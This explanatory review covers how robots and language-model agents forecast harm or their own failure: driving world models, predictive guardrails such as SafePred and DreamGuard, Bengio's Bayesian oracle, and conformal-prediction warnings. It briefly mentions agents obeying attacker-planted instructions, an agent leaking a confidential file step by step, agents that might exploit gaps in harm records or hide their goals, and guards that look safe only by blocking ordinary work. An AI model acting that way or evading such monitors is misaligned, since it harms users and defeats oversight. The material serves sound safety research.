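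Simulating further ahead did not always help in the corridor, because the engine became more likely to find a danger on every route, and a robot that rejects every dangerous action would then stand still. The researchers therefore varied the look-ahead between 7.5 and 15 s for each action. If an action looked safe, the system lengthened its look-ahead by 50 percent at the next update. If it looked dangerous, the system shortened the look-ahead by 20 percent and immediately simulated the action again.

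A simulator can also be wrong about what others will do because they are making predictions too. Robohub's *the pedestrian experiment* describes two robots with internal simulators approaching each other. Sometimes both stepped aside in the same direction, as people do when they meet on a pavement. Each robot's forecast is out of date as soon as the other acts on its own forecast. The same could happen between the yard truck and a worker trying to guess which way it will turn.

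### Dry runs that explain a refusal

An operator can also have a machine test an action in advance. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose this for a wheeled robot that patrols a store of low-level nuclear waste. The robot measures radiation at a series of waypoints and has to keep a set distance from the steel drums that hold the waste.

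In one example, an inspector asks why the robot can't go to a certain waypoint. A component called the Explainer passes the instruction to go there to the robot's decision-making program as a dry run, so the robot doesn't move. The program fails to find a plan for reaching the waypoint, and the Explainer reports that the map shows the waypoint closer to a drum than the rules allow. Finding the reason is easier than it would be with a neural network because the program reasons with explicit beliefs and rules, so the Explainer can look up which of them blocked the plan.

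A consequence engine predicts what will physically happen, whereas this dry run tests whether the program would accept an order. The dry run can't reveal a danger missing from the map or the rules. A worker who had entered the store unannounced would not affect the answer unless the robot had detected them and had a rule about people. But the dry run does give the operator a reason, which a danger score of 10 does not, so an operator who knows the map is out of date can see at once that the refusal may be mistaken. Luckcuck and colleagues also note that a shorter explanation may be better in an emergency, because a long one takes time to read. They had not yet built the system, so no results show whether operators would find the explanations useful.

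### Learning the simulator from recordings

Programming a simulator by hand is practical for five identical robots in a corridor but hardly for a city street, so developers of automated vehicles train world models on recorded driving. Given a camera image and a planned path, such a model generates a video of what might happen next. Its assumptions about other people are implicit in the training data, so it will tend to make them behave as they did in the recordings.

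*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, shows that two existing world models, Vista and GEM, failed to predict most of the real crashes they were tested on. Standard driving datasets contain almost no crashes, and when a risky moment does occur, someone nearly always resolves it in time. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents and gave each model a frame from shortly before the collision and the path the car actually took. Given a frame from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. Both did worse with earlier frames.

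The videos looked realistic, but they left out the crashes that had happened in reality. In one, a van crossing the road vanished. In another, the car in front sped away just before the rear-end collision. Most often the model's own car slowed down or stopped, even though the researchers had specified that it would keep going. An operator who relied on such a forecast would get no warning before a crash.

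The researchers then trained a model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and accident footage, with extra weight on the parts of the image that contained other road users. It generated a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes, but it also generated collisions in 8 percent of 50 harmless clips from the same source as the accident videos, compared with 2 percent for the other two models. In 100 clips of ordinary city driving, no model had a false-alarm rate above 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, a system that checked once a second would give 36 false alarms an hour.

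The researchers also tested the model on recordings from a real van. In six trials, a safety driver approached at low speed while a pedestrian dummy on a cart crossed the van's path, sometimes from behind a parked car. At ten moments in each trial, each model had to choose between driving on and braking, and the researchers counted the driver's own choice as correct. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model always chose to brake, while Vista did so only 30 percent of the time. Before the crossing began, Vista was always right and the new model was right 90 percent of the time. In all three of its mistakes, it braked slightly too early. The test was small, with six trials and one dummy, and the software never controlled the van.

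The 86 percent figure matters for automatic braking, but half a second is far too short for an operator to react. An operator would need an equally good forecast several seconds earlier.

A simpler approach is to skip the separate forecast and use the scores that a robot's control software already gives to its possible actions, in the hope that dangerous actions score lower. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested this with software agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. It measured the probability that a step leading to a collision gets a higher risk score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Results for the agents' own scores ranged from 0.301 to 0.673, depending on the agent and the type of score. Distances measured with a depth camera did better, at 0.759 to 0.832 on one of the test sets.

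An agent's recent movements were the best predictor of collisions, with scores of up to 0.981, but mainly for repeat collisions. Predicting the first collision, the one a warning is supposed to prevent, required the distances.

Any method that compares possible actions is limited by the actions available. In the same study, when an agent was about to do something risky, it had a safe alternative that it rated nearly as highly in only 0.4 to 4.0 percent of cases. For some agents, there was often no suitable alternative at all. Even a perfect forecast would then show a problem with every option, so a better one would have to come from elsewhere. The study's solution was a guard that blocks the forward movement and makes the agent turn instead. For the yard truck, an operator could send it round the other side of the building.

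## Predicting the consequences of a software agent's actions

A software agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by clicking, typing, running commands and calling other programs. A command can finish without an error and still cause trouble days later because something else depended on what it changed. Predicting harm therefore requires forecasting changes to files, permissions and services rather than physical motion, and the harm may be many steps ahead.

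### Harm that a check of the action misses

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must set up the Python programming language for a software project. The project's instructions don't mention a virtual environment, a separate installation that doesn't affect the rest of the computer, so the agent tries to change the whole system's Python version. This looks like a harmless upgrade, and it gets the project's code running. But package managers (programs that install and update other software) and critical services on the same machine depend on the old version, and they break. Repairing the damage can require reinstalling the system.

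Many agents run under a guardrail, a program that reviews each proposed action and can block it. Chen and colleagues call a guardrail reactive if it evaluates the action using only the current state of the computer. Such a guardrail can stop a click on a phishing link, but it would probably let the Python change through, because nothing is wrong yet when it checks.

Harm can also build up over several actions. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they leak a confidential document. A guardrail that tracked where the file came from could catch this at the last step. In the Python case, a single action does the damage, so tracking earlier actions doesn't help. The guardrail has to identify or infer what else depends on what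 the agent is about to change.

### How SafePred forecasts consequences

SafePred is a predictive guardrail, which means that it forecasts what a proposed action will lead to before the agent carries it out. Its world model is a language model that writes the forecast in ordinary words. Before the agent starts work, another language model turns the organisation's safety documents into a list of policies and merges duplicates. The list also includes a general policy that every action must serve the task. Each proposed action then goes through these steps:

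1. The world model receives a description of what is on the screen, the action, the task, the policies, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan.
2. It makes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen.
3. It makes a long-term forecast of whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle or do something irreversible.
4. It compares both forecasts with the policies, lists any violations and explains them.
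5. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score.
6. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it receives the explanation and a suggestion, revises its plan and proposes something else, which goes through the same check.

Chen and colleagues made the long-term forecast a single judgement rather than simulating one future screen after another, because errors would accumulate and an attacker could change the situation at any point. The forecast therefore covers the kind of consequence but not its timing, so an operator cannot tell how much time there is to respond.

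In one case, an agent was about to type the placeholder "password" into a prompt for administrator rights. The world model predicted that the password might end up in logs or scripts where others could read it. After receiving this feedback, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to type the real password.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP, with an agent built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. OS-Harm is a set of tasks in office programs, code editors and the operating system, and they used the 100 that test whether the agent obeys an attacker's planted instructions or misbehaves on its own. WASP consists of web tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions for the agent. The table compares SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, by the percentage of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies and the percentage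 it completed.

| | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

Most of this improvement has little to do with delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks as short-term risks and only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term ones. The agent complied on 41 of those 44 tasks without a guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred. They report that the agent with SafePred completed 35.0 percent of the long-term tasks, but that is the figure for all 100 tasks. Their other results imply that it completed 11 of the 44, or 25 percent, compared with 10 without a guardrail. So the evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm comes from three tasks, and a language model judged whether the agent had complied.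 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks include little harm that is delayed or builds up.

The guardrail nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and tripled the time per task. It also needed a strong world model. With smaller open models, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without a guardrail, or fewer, partly because these models flagged reasonable exploration as dangerous. The world model sometimes treated text planted by an attacker as an ordinary warning message. Chen and colleagues attribute such errors to policies that don't define harm clearly enough.

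### Cheaper forecasts from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; originally named Pro2Guard) makes its forecast by counting how often one situation has led to another in recorded runs, without using a language model. An expert first chooses yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. In the paper's example, 31 of the 184 recorded moves from the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", so the system estimates the probability of that move at about 17 percent. It also gives a small probability to moves that are possible but never occurred in the recordings.

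These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is unsafe and 0 if the task has ended safely. For every other state, it is the average of *p* over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose, with constructed figures, that a robot standing at a lit stove finishes cooking and turns the stove off 70 percent of the time and walks away the other 30 percent. Once away, it returns 60 percent of the time and otherwise stays away too long, which breaks a safety rule. Then

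*p*(kitchen) = 0.3 × *p*(away)

*p*(away) = 0.6 × *p*(kitchen) + 0.4,

which gives *p*(away) ≈ 0.49 and *p*(kitchen) ≈ 0.15. If the system sends an alert whenever the probability of staying safe falls below 80 percent, it is silent while the robot cooks (85 percent) and sounds as soon as the robot leaves (51 percent). At that moment the robot hasn't broken any rule, and turning back is still easy.

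The chain predicts from the present state alone, so it makes the same prediction for a robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago, unless the expert included the time away among the facts. The method would also miss the Python damage unless someone had tracked which services depend on Python and a recorded run had broken those services.

In the best cases, Wang and colleagues' system predicted traffic violations and collisions in driving scenarios 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms, and 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent still completed about 80 percent as many tasks as it had without monitoring. Halting the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94 percent but reduced the number of completed tasks further. Each check took less than 50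 milliseconds in the household tasks and about 100 milliseconds in the driving scenarios.

DreamGuard, the system that Lin and colleagues built, is also fast, but it learns its own description of the situation. A language model converts each step into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses them to update a running summary of fixed size. From the summary and the proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and derives two scores from it, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. For the second score, Lin and colleagues labelled the steps leading up to a hazardous one. A step *n* steps before the hazard received the label

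e^(−(*n* − 1)/ρ),

where ρ sets how quickly the label shrinks with distance. If ρ were 3, the step just before the hazard would count as 1 and a step four before it as 0.37. The system then lets the action pass, blocks it, or holds it when the evidence is weak or has accumulated slowly.

DreamGuard's average check takes 25 milliseconds. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates over several steps, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3 percent of the unsafe runs and gave false alarms in 3.7 percent of the safe ones. It intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first hazardous action. Lin and colleagues ran SafePred on the same benchmark, where it caught 37.0 percent of the unsafe runs, gave false alarms in 44.4 percent of the safe ones and took 7.7 seconds per check.

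That comparison favours DreamGuard because it had trained on other runs from SafetyDrift. Judging by the percentages, the test also probably included only a few dozen runs, so a different result in one run would shift them by almost four points. On three other benchmarks, with the thresholds unchanged, DreamGuard caught 74 to 77 percent of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10 to 29 percent of the safe ones. On one of these, ASSE-Security, it intervened before the first hazardous action in only 34.8 percent of the unsafe runs, but the hazards in these benchmarks are mostly immediate and leave little time for an early warning.

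Lin and colleagues also tested whether the forecast itself helped. When DreamGuard scored the current summary instead of a prediction of the next one, it caught almost as many unsafe runs on ASSE-Security (76.1 percent, down from 77.2), but false alarms rose from 9.8 to 25.4 percent. Forecasting mainly helped the system recognise which suspicious actions would turn out to be harmless.

### A separate predictor that bounds the probability of harm

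None of these systems guarantees that the true risk is below the number it reports. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues look for such a guarantee in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that could make these predictions. It would be non-agentic, meaning that it estimates probabilities but doesn't pursue goals of its own. It would check every action a separate agent proposes and block or replace any whose estimated risk of harm exceeded a threshold.

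Several theories of how the world works may fit the available data but make different predictions about whether an action is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can outvote the member who correctly foresees harm. Following the most pessimistic member is always safe, but it lets a member with a far-fetched theory veto an action. They propose weighing each member's pessimism by how plausible that member's theory is.

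Let *P*(τ | *D*) be the probability of theory τ after seeing the data *D*, and let *h*(τ) be the probability of harm from the proposed action if τ is true. The "cautious" theory is the one with the largest value of *P*(τ | *D*) × *h*(τ). The following example uses made-up figures for three theories about a command that deletes a folder.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true | Product |
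|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the folder | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| A monthly report uses it | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.036 |
| It holds the only backup | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

The average risk, which is the sum of the products, is about 5 percent, so a guardrail with a threshold of 10 percent would allow the command if it used the average. The cautious theory is the second one, so the proposed bound is 40 percent, and a guardrail that uses this bound blocks the command.

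The proof starts from the definition of the cautious theory, which makes its product at least as large as the true theory's. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable, so the cautious theory is no more probable than the true one. Since its product is still at least as large, the probability it gives to harm must be at least as high as the true probability.

In the example, the bound holds if either of the first two theories is true. If the folder holds the only backup, the true risk is 95 percent and the bound of 40 percent is far too low, because the data haven't yet made that theory the most probable. Bengio and colleagues prove that some amount of data is enough but not how much, so an operator couldn't tell from the theorem whether the guardrail had enough data.

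Other assumptions are also demanding. The true theory must be among those the predictor considers and must start with a probability above zero. The observations must be independent of one another, which an agent's successive actions are not. Bengio and colleagues have a version for dependent data, but its bounds hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally makes them looser. Somebody also has to define harm and supply data about it, and a computer has to estimate the probabilities of a vast number of theories.

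If the predictor learns of harm through some record, an agent could look for rare situations in which harm occurs but the record doesn't show it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that it isn't known whether a guardrail based on such a predictor could guarantee absolute safety, especially if the agent hides its goals, and suggests that stronger guarantees may require constraints on the agent's own design.

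*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for what agents should be able to do, makes a probabilistic guarantee of this sort the highest of its three levels of safety. One of its examples is an agent that carries out only actions rated 99.9 percent safe. If each action really had a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 actions would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An agent that takes many actions therefore needs a much stricter guarantee for each one.

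### Whether forecasts make agents safer

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SafePred-style forecasts, written by language models, under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no forecast. In the second, the forecast was advisory, and the agent could consult it as a tool but did not have to follow it. In the third, the forecast was binding, and a guard checked the agent's actions, blocked those it predicted to be risky and asked for a revision. In the main comparison, the same language model chose the actions and made the forecasts.

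The evaluation on digital work used the HarnessAudit benchmark, which scores safety (how well an agent stays within its permissions) and completion (how much of the task it completes), each from 0 to 100. The table lists safety first.

| Model | No forecast | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
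| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Binding forecasts made all four models 3 to 10 points safer here, although two of them completed noticeably less work. Advisory forecasts made two models slightly safer and two slightly less safe.

The simulated household tasks came from the IS-Bench benchmark. The next table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety, then the percentage it completed regardless of safety.

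| Model | No forecast | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 / 77.6 | 24.2 / 77.6 | 22.4 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 / 96.2 | 20.0 / 96.8 | 33.0 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 / 98.7 | 28.9 / 96.6 | 21.2 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 / 97.5 | 22.0 / 95.0 | 26.0 / 94.0 |

On the household tasks, binding forecasts helped only Gemini. Compared with no forecast, they used about 6.3 times as many tokens per digital task and 3.15 times as many per household task.

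Advice did so little partly because the agents seldom asked for it. Depending on the model, they consulted the forecast at least once in 25 to 47 percent of the digital runs and in 0 to 16 percent of the household runs. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it in the household runs, yet its safe completions were 5.5 points lower when the tool was available. No forecast can have caused that drop, so differences of a few points in these tables may be due to chance. On the digital tasks, agents nearly always changed their next action after consulting the forecast, but at most 20 percent of the recorded outcomes were corrections from unsafe to safe.

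Using a different model as the predictor didn't change the pattern. When Qwen acted and either Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash predicted the consequences, forecasts given as advice lowered the safety score by about 5 or 6 points, and binding forecasts raised it by about 3 or 4.

The forecasts were often poor. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and asked whether a later action would be risky, looking up to six actions ahead in digital tasks and three in household tasks. Overall accuracy often stayed high while the hit rate, the share of risky actions flagged, was low. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 of 100 actions are risky and a model flags only 2 of them and nothing else, it is 97 percent accurate but misses 3 of the 5 risky actions. For several models, the hit rate dropped sharply beyond the first action, though not at every step. To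 judge the fourth action, a model must in effect guess the second and third, so it has to predict what the agent will do as well as how the computer will respond.

### When a safer agent is one that did less

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately damaged the forecasts but left the guard in place. These are Qwen's scores on the digital tasks.

| What the agent and the guard received | Safety | Completion |
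|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text as the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| The opposite of the forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| The result of trying the action in a separate copy of the system | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Safety was higher with an irrelevant explanation than with a real one. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains don't depend on agents understanding the forecasts. But four of their five kinds of damage, including this one, left the judgement "risky" or "not risky" intact, so the guard could still block dangerous actions. The agent lost the reason and the suggested alternative, which would explain why it finished fewer tasks. The effect also varied between models. GLM's safety score was also higher with unrelated text than with normal forecasts, but Gemini's fell.

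When the forecast was reversed, the guard blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky, yet safety rose to its highest level. With the same reversal, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. The safety score deducts points for violations, and an agent that can't complete ordinary steps rarely gets far enough to commit one.

Suppose an agent must take eight harmless steps before the one that leaks data, and a guard that cannot detect leaks has a 20 percent chance of ending the run at each harmless step. The agent reaches the leak in only 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, of runs, so the guard would be credited with preventing about 83 percent of leaks.

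The same thing can happen without a forecast. When Chen and colleagues just added general safety instructions to their agent's prompt, the agent complied with the policies in all 44 long-term tasks but completed only one.

One remedy is to count only the tasks that an agent completes safely, so that it gets no credit for doing nothing. By that measure, SafePred improved the OS-Harm result from 22 to 34 of 100 tasks, a much lower figure than 99 percent compliance. The measure also gives no credit for stopping when a task can't be done safely, even though stopping is then the right outcome. A separate set of harmless tasks shows more directly how much a guardrail interferes with an agent's work. In a live test with an agent built on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.9 percent while the agent kept a utility rate of 90.4 percent.

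Trying an action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system, shows what better forecasts could achieve. It didn't improve on the normal forecast for Qwen or GLM. For Gemini, it raised safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly increased completion, so at least one model could use accurate information. Some violations still remained because a sandbox shows the immediate result of one action, not what the agent will do next.

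In some recorded runs, agents misused forecasts. One agent consulted the forecast before filing a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The forecast gave zero risk, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. In another run, a household agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

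### Who receives the forecast

A person in that kitchen would have moved the mug. Yet in most of these designs no person ever sees the forecast.

| System | Form of the forecast | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| SafePred | Consequences in words, violated policies and a score | The agent receives it and revises its action and plan |
| ProbGuard | Probability of staying safe | The monitor prompts or halts the agent; Wang and colleagues also mention asking a person for help |
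| DreamGuard | Two risk scores | Software passes, holds or blocks the action |
| Bengio and colleagues' proposal | Upper limit on the probability of harm | A check rejects the action if the limit is too high |

An agent's forecast of a hazard counts as a warning here only if it reaches the operator. Some agents ask the operator for permission before they act, but the prompt helps little if it shows only a command whose consequences the operator can't foresee.

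An operator needs different things from a forecast than the agent does. The agent can revise an action several times within a minute, and it already has the task, its plan and its recent steps in memory. An operator who has been doing something else has none of that context in mind. D'Oro and colleagues say that an agent should let people follow its progress, understand the consequences of its actions and take back control, and that it should reveal its reasoning and plans "at a depth suitable to inform oversight".

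For the Python case, a message to the operator might read: "The agent is about to replace the Python version that this computer's own services use. Those services may stop working, and undoing the change could require reinstalling the system. Using a virtual environment would avoid this." The message describes the action, the predicted harm, how hard it would be to undo, and an alternative. SafePred's written output already contains most of this information, but it is meant for a language model. DreamGuard produces only scores, so another program would have to write the message.

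Early warnings need more explanation than late ones. If DreamGuard holds an action three steps before a predicted leak, the operator sees an agent moving a file between folders, which looks harmless. To judge the warning, the operator has to know that the file is confidential and that the next steps may lead to a public link. The operator also has to know how often such warnings have been right, since the harmful action hasn't happened yet and may never happen.

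Unlike a moving truck, a software agent can often wait for an answer before executing a command. This gives the operator time to check the world model's guesses, for example about which services on the computer use Python.

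## Predicting the system's own failure

A machine can warn that it is about to fail without predicting what harm would follow. If a robot arm is losing its grip on a glass, the arm's software may be unable to tell whether the glass would land on a cushion or someone's foot, but the operator can look and judge.

Failure warnings are very important for robots that run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in these robots, reports that they succeed in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at familiar tasks but in only 30 to 60 percent at new ones.

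### Signs of a coming failure

One sign that a system may fail is disagreement among its estimates. A developer can train several networks on the same data, or draw several answers from one network, and measure how far the answers differ. Suppose the constructed yard truck has three networks that estimate how far the road ahead is clear. If low sun makes their estimates 55 m, 42 m and 9 m, at least two are wrong, and the truck can report the problem without identifying which. Producing several answers takes more computing time. In the tests in *SAFE*, drawing ten plans instead of one made two robot programs 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

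A machine can also check whether its input resembles its training data. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested several measures of novelty. One uses a network with fixed random weights to turn each input into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, but only for inputs from successful runs. When it reproduces them badly, the input is probably unlike anything in those runs. But this check would raise constant alarms on a robot that handles new objects all day. The measures can also overlook what matters, as Xu and colleagues noticed when theirs sometimes tracked simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, more closely than the camera images.

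Many robots plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. A method called STAC compares the overlapping parts. If one plan has the robot reaching left and the next has it reaching right, something may be wrong. However, STAC can miss a failure when the robot sticks to a bad plan, and can raise a false alarm when it switches between two good ones. The version that Xu and colleagues tested was also slow. It drew 256 plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, and it usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended. STAC's accuracy varied widely in *SAFE*. On new tasks, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one 85 percent of the time for one robot program and 48 percent for another, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

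The remaining approach is to train a classifier on recorded runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. The classifier needs failures to learn from, and these vary a lot. Xu and colleagues show six different ways that one robot program failed to put a square block on a peg. A classifier trained on those six might not recognise a new kind of failure.

The hardest case for all these methods is a confident error, in which the machine is wrong but shows no sign of uncertainty. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) put the same question to a language model 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time, and in some cases the model never chose the right answer. The yard truck would make such an error about the overhanging steel pipes that its sensors miss. All three networks would report a clear road, and the plan would stay the same from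 one moment to the next. A classifier could recognise the danger only if its training had included something similar.

### Setting a warning level with a stated miss rate

Each method produces a risk score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the system warns. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can set this level from recorded cases so that the system misses no more than a stated share of failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) adapted it to robot warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*.

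Suppose the yard company has recorded *n* occasions on which the truck's software lost track of a person, together with the risk score before each one. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks a number *k*. The truck then warns whenever its score reaches the *k*-th smallest score on the list, and

chance of missing a new failure ≤ *k* / (*n* + 1).

To see why, add the new failure's score to the list, which makes *n* + 1 scores. If nothing distinguishes the new failure from the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). The truck misses the failure only if the new score is below the *k*-th smallest recorded score. The new score is then among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1, which has a probability of at most *k*/(*n* + 1).

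With 99 recorded failures and *k* = 5, the limit is 5/100, or 5 percent. If the fifth smallest score is 0.22, the truck warns at 0.22.

With *n* recorded failures, the lowest possible limit on the miss rate is 1/(*n* + 1), when *k* = 1. A company therefore needs at least 19 recorded failures to promise a 5 percent miss rate, and at least 999 to promise 0.1 percent. Nobody will have that many for accidents that almost never happen, although simulated failures may help if they resemble real ones.

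Luo and colleagues use a safety score, so in their version low numbers mean danger. They limit the miss rate to ε + 1/(*n* + 1), where the designer chooses ε. They tested the method on recorded driving from Boston and Singapore, where the system had to warn that another road user would come too close. The miss rate stayed within the limit even with only 50 to 70 dangerous situations to set the level, and false alarms were generally well below 1 percent.

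### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds only if new failures resemble the recorded ones. Formally, they must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new failures is equally likely. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior among the things that break this condition in practice. Warnings can also break it, because once operators prevent most of the failures the truck warns of, the new failures on record are mainly the ones it missed. A change in the base rate alone does not affect the guarantee, because the rule uses only the failures, not the number of harmless situations between them.

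The guarantee is also an average. Suppose that 80 percent of the truck's failures happen in dry weather and the system misses 1 percent of those, while it misses 21 percent of the failures in rain. The overall miss rate is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.05,

exactly as promised, but an operator on a rainy night has four times the stated risk of getting no warning. Misses can also come together. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will have at most one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet, since the same fog could defeat every vehicle at once.

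The average is also taken over the possible collections of recordings, so a level set from one collection may miss more failures than the average. With 99 failures and *k* = 5, roughly one collection in ten would produce a level that misses more than 8 percent. Ren and colleagues guard against this by using 400 examples and a slightly stricter setting, so their guarantee holds for 99 percent of the collections they might have drawn.

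Finally, the rule doesn't limit false alarms. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues used a network that estimates whether a robot will manage to pick up an object. With ε at 5 percent, the system missed 5 percent of the failures and gave false alarms for 11 percent of the successful grasps. When they replaced the network's estimates with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but false alarms rose to 90 to 95 percent of the successful grasps. Random numbers can't distinguish failures from successes, so the system had to warn about roughly 95 percent of all grasps to catch 95 percent of the failures.

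### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Ren and colleagues built KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. It started a line of work on robots that act alone only when the choice is clear. In one example, a person tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model then gives each option a probability, as if it were answering a multiple-choice question. Conformal prediction uses recorded examples with known answers to set a minimum probability, chosen so that the right option will reach it in, say, 85 percent of new cases. The robot discards every option below the minimum. If only one option remains, the robot carries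 it out, and otherwise it asks a person for help. For example, if the remaining options are to pick up a plastic bowl or another bowl, the person chooses the plastic one.

In 50 trials, a real robot arm had to sort toy food by a person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. With KnowNo, the arm succeeded in 74 percent of trials, close to the 75 percent target, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58 percent of the steps and at least once in 92 percent of the trials, so the person would have had to stay nearby. A simpler method without conformal prediction had about the same success rate but asked at 72 percent of the steps.

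A poor language model makes the robot ask for help more often. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two options on the list. In a planning test without a physical robot, KnowNo still reached its target with GPT-3.5 but asked for help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for the language model in the main experiments.

If only one option remains and it is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking. The guarantee limits how often this happens on average, but it can't identify when it will happen. It also assumes that the language model has an accurate description of the scene, the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

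Later researchers addressed the last of these assumptions by applying conformal prediction to the robot's movements. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people label when a robot has behaved unsafely. The system learns from these labels to flag a chosen share of future errors, and it can switch the robot to a safer backup mode when it flags one. Xu and colleagues study robots that learn movements by imitating people, and they cite KnowNo as earlier work that does not cover such robots.

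### Monitoring a robot while it works

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, a system that learns only from successful runs because nobody can list every way a robot might fail. They tested it on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To provoke failures in simulation, they moved the camera by 10 cm during a run. With the real robot, they pulled at the towel, crumpled it beforehand or swapped it for one of a new colour.

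Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, was about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. Guessing would give 50 percent. These figures average the results of the best of several signals in each test, so a designer who has to choose one signal in advance would probably do worse. The most consistent signal was a measure of novelty that took about 0.04 seconds per step.

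FAIL-Detect guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on misses, because it sets its warning threshold using only successful runs. If a system takes the highest score from each of *n* successful runs and warns above the *k*-th largest of them, the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), but the system might still miss any share of the failures. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a robot's "95 percent guarantee" limits false alarms or misses.

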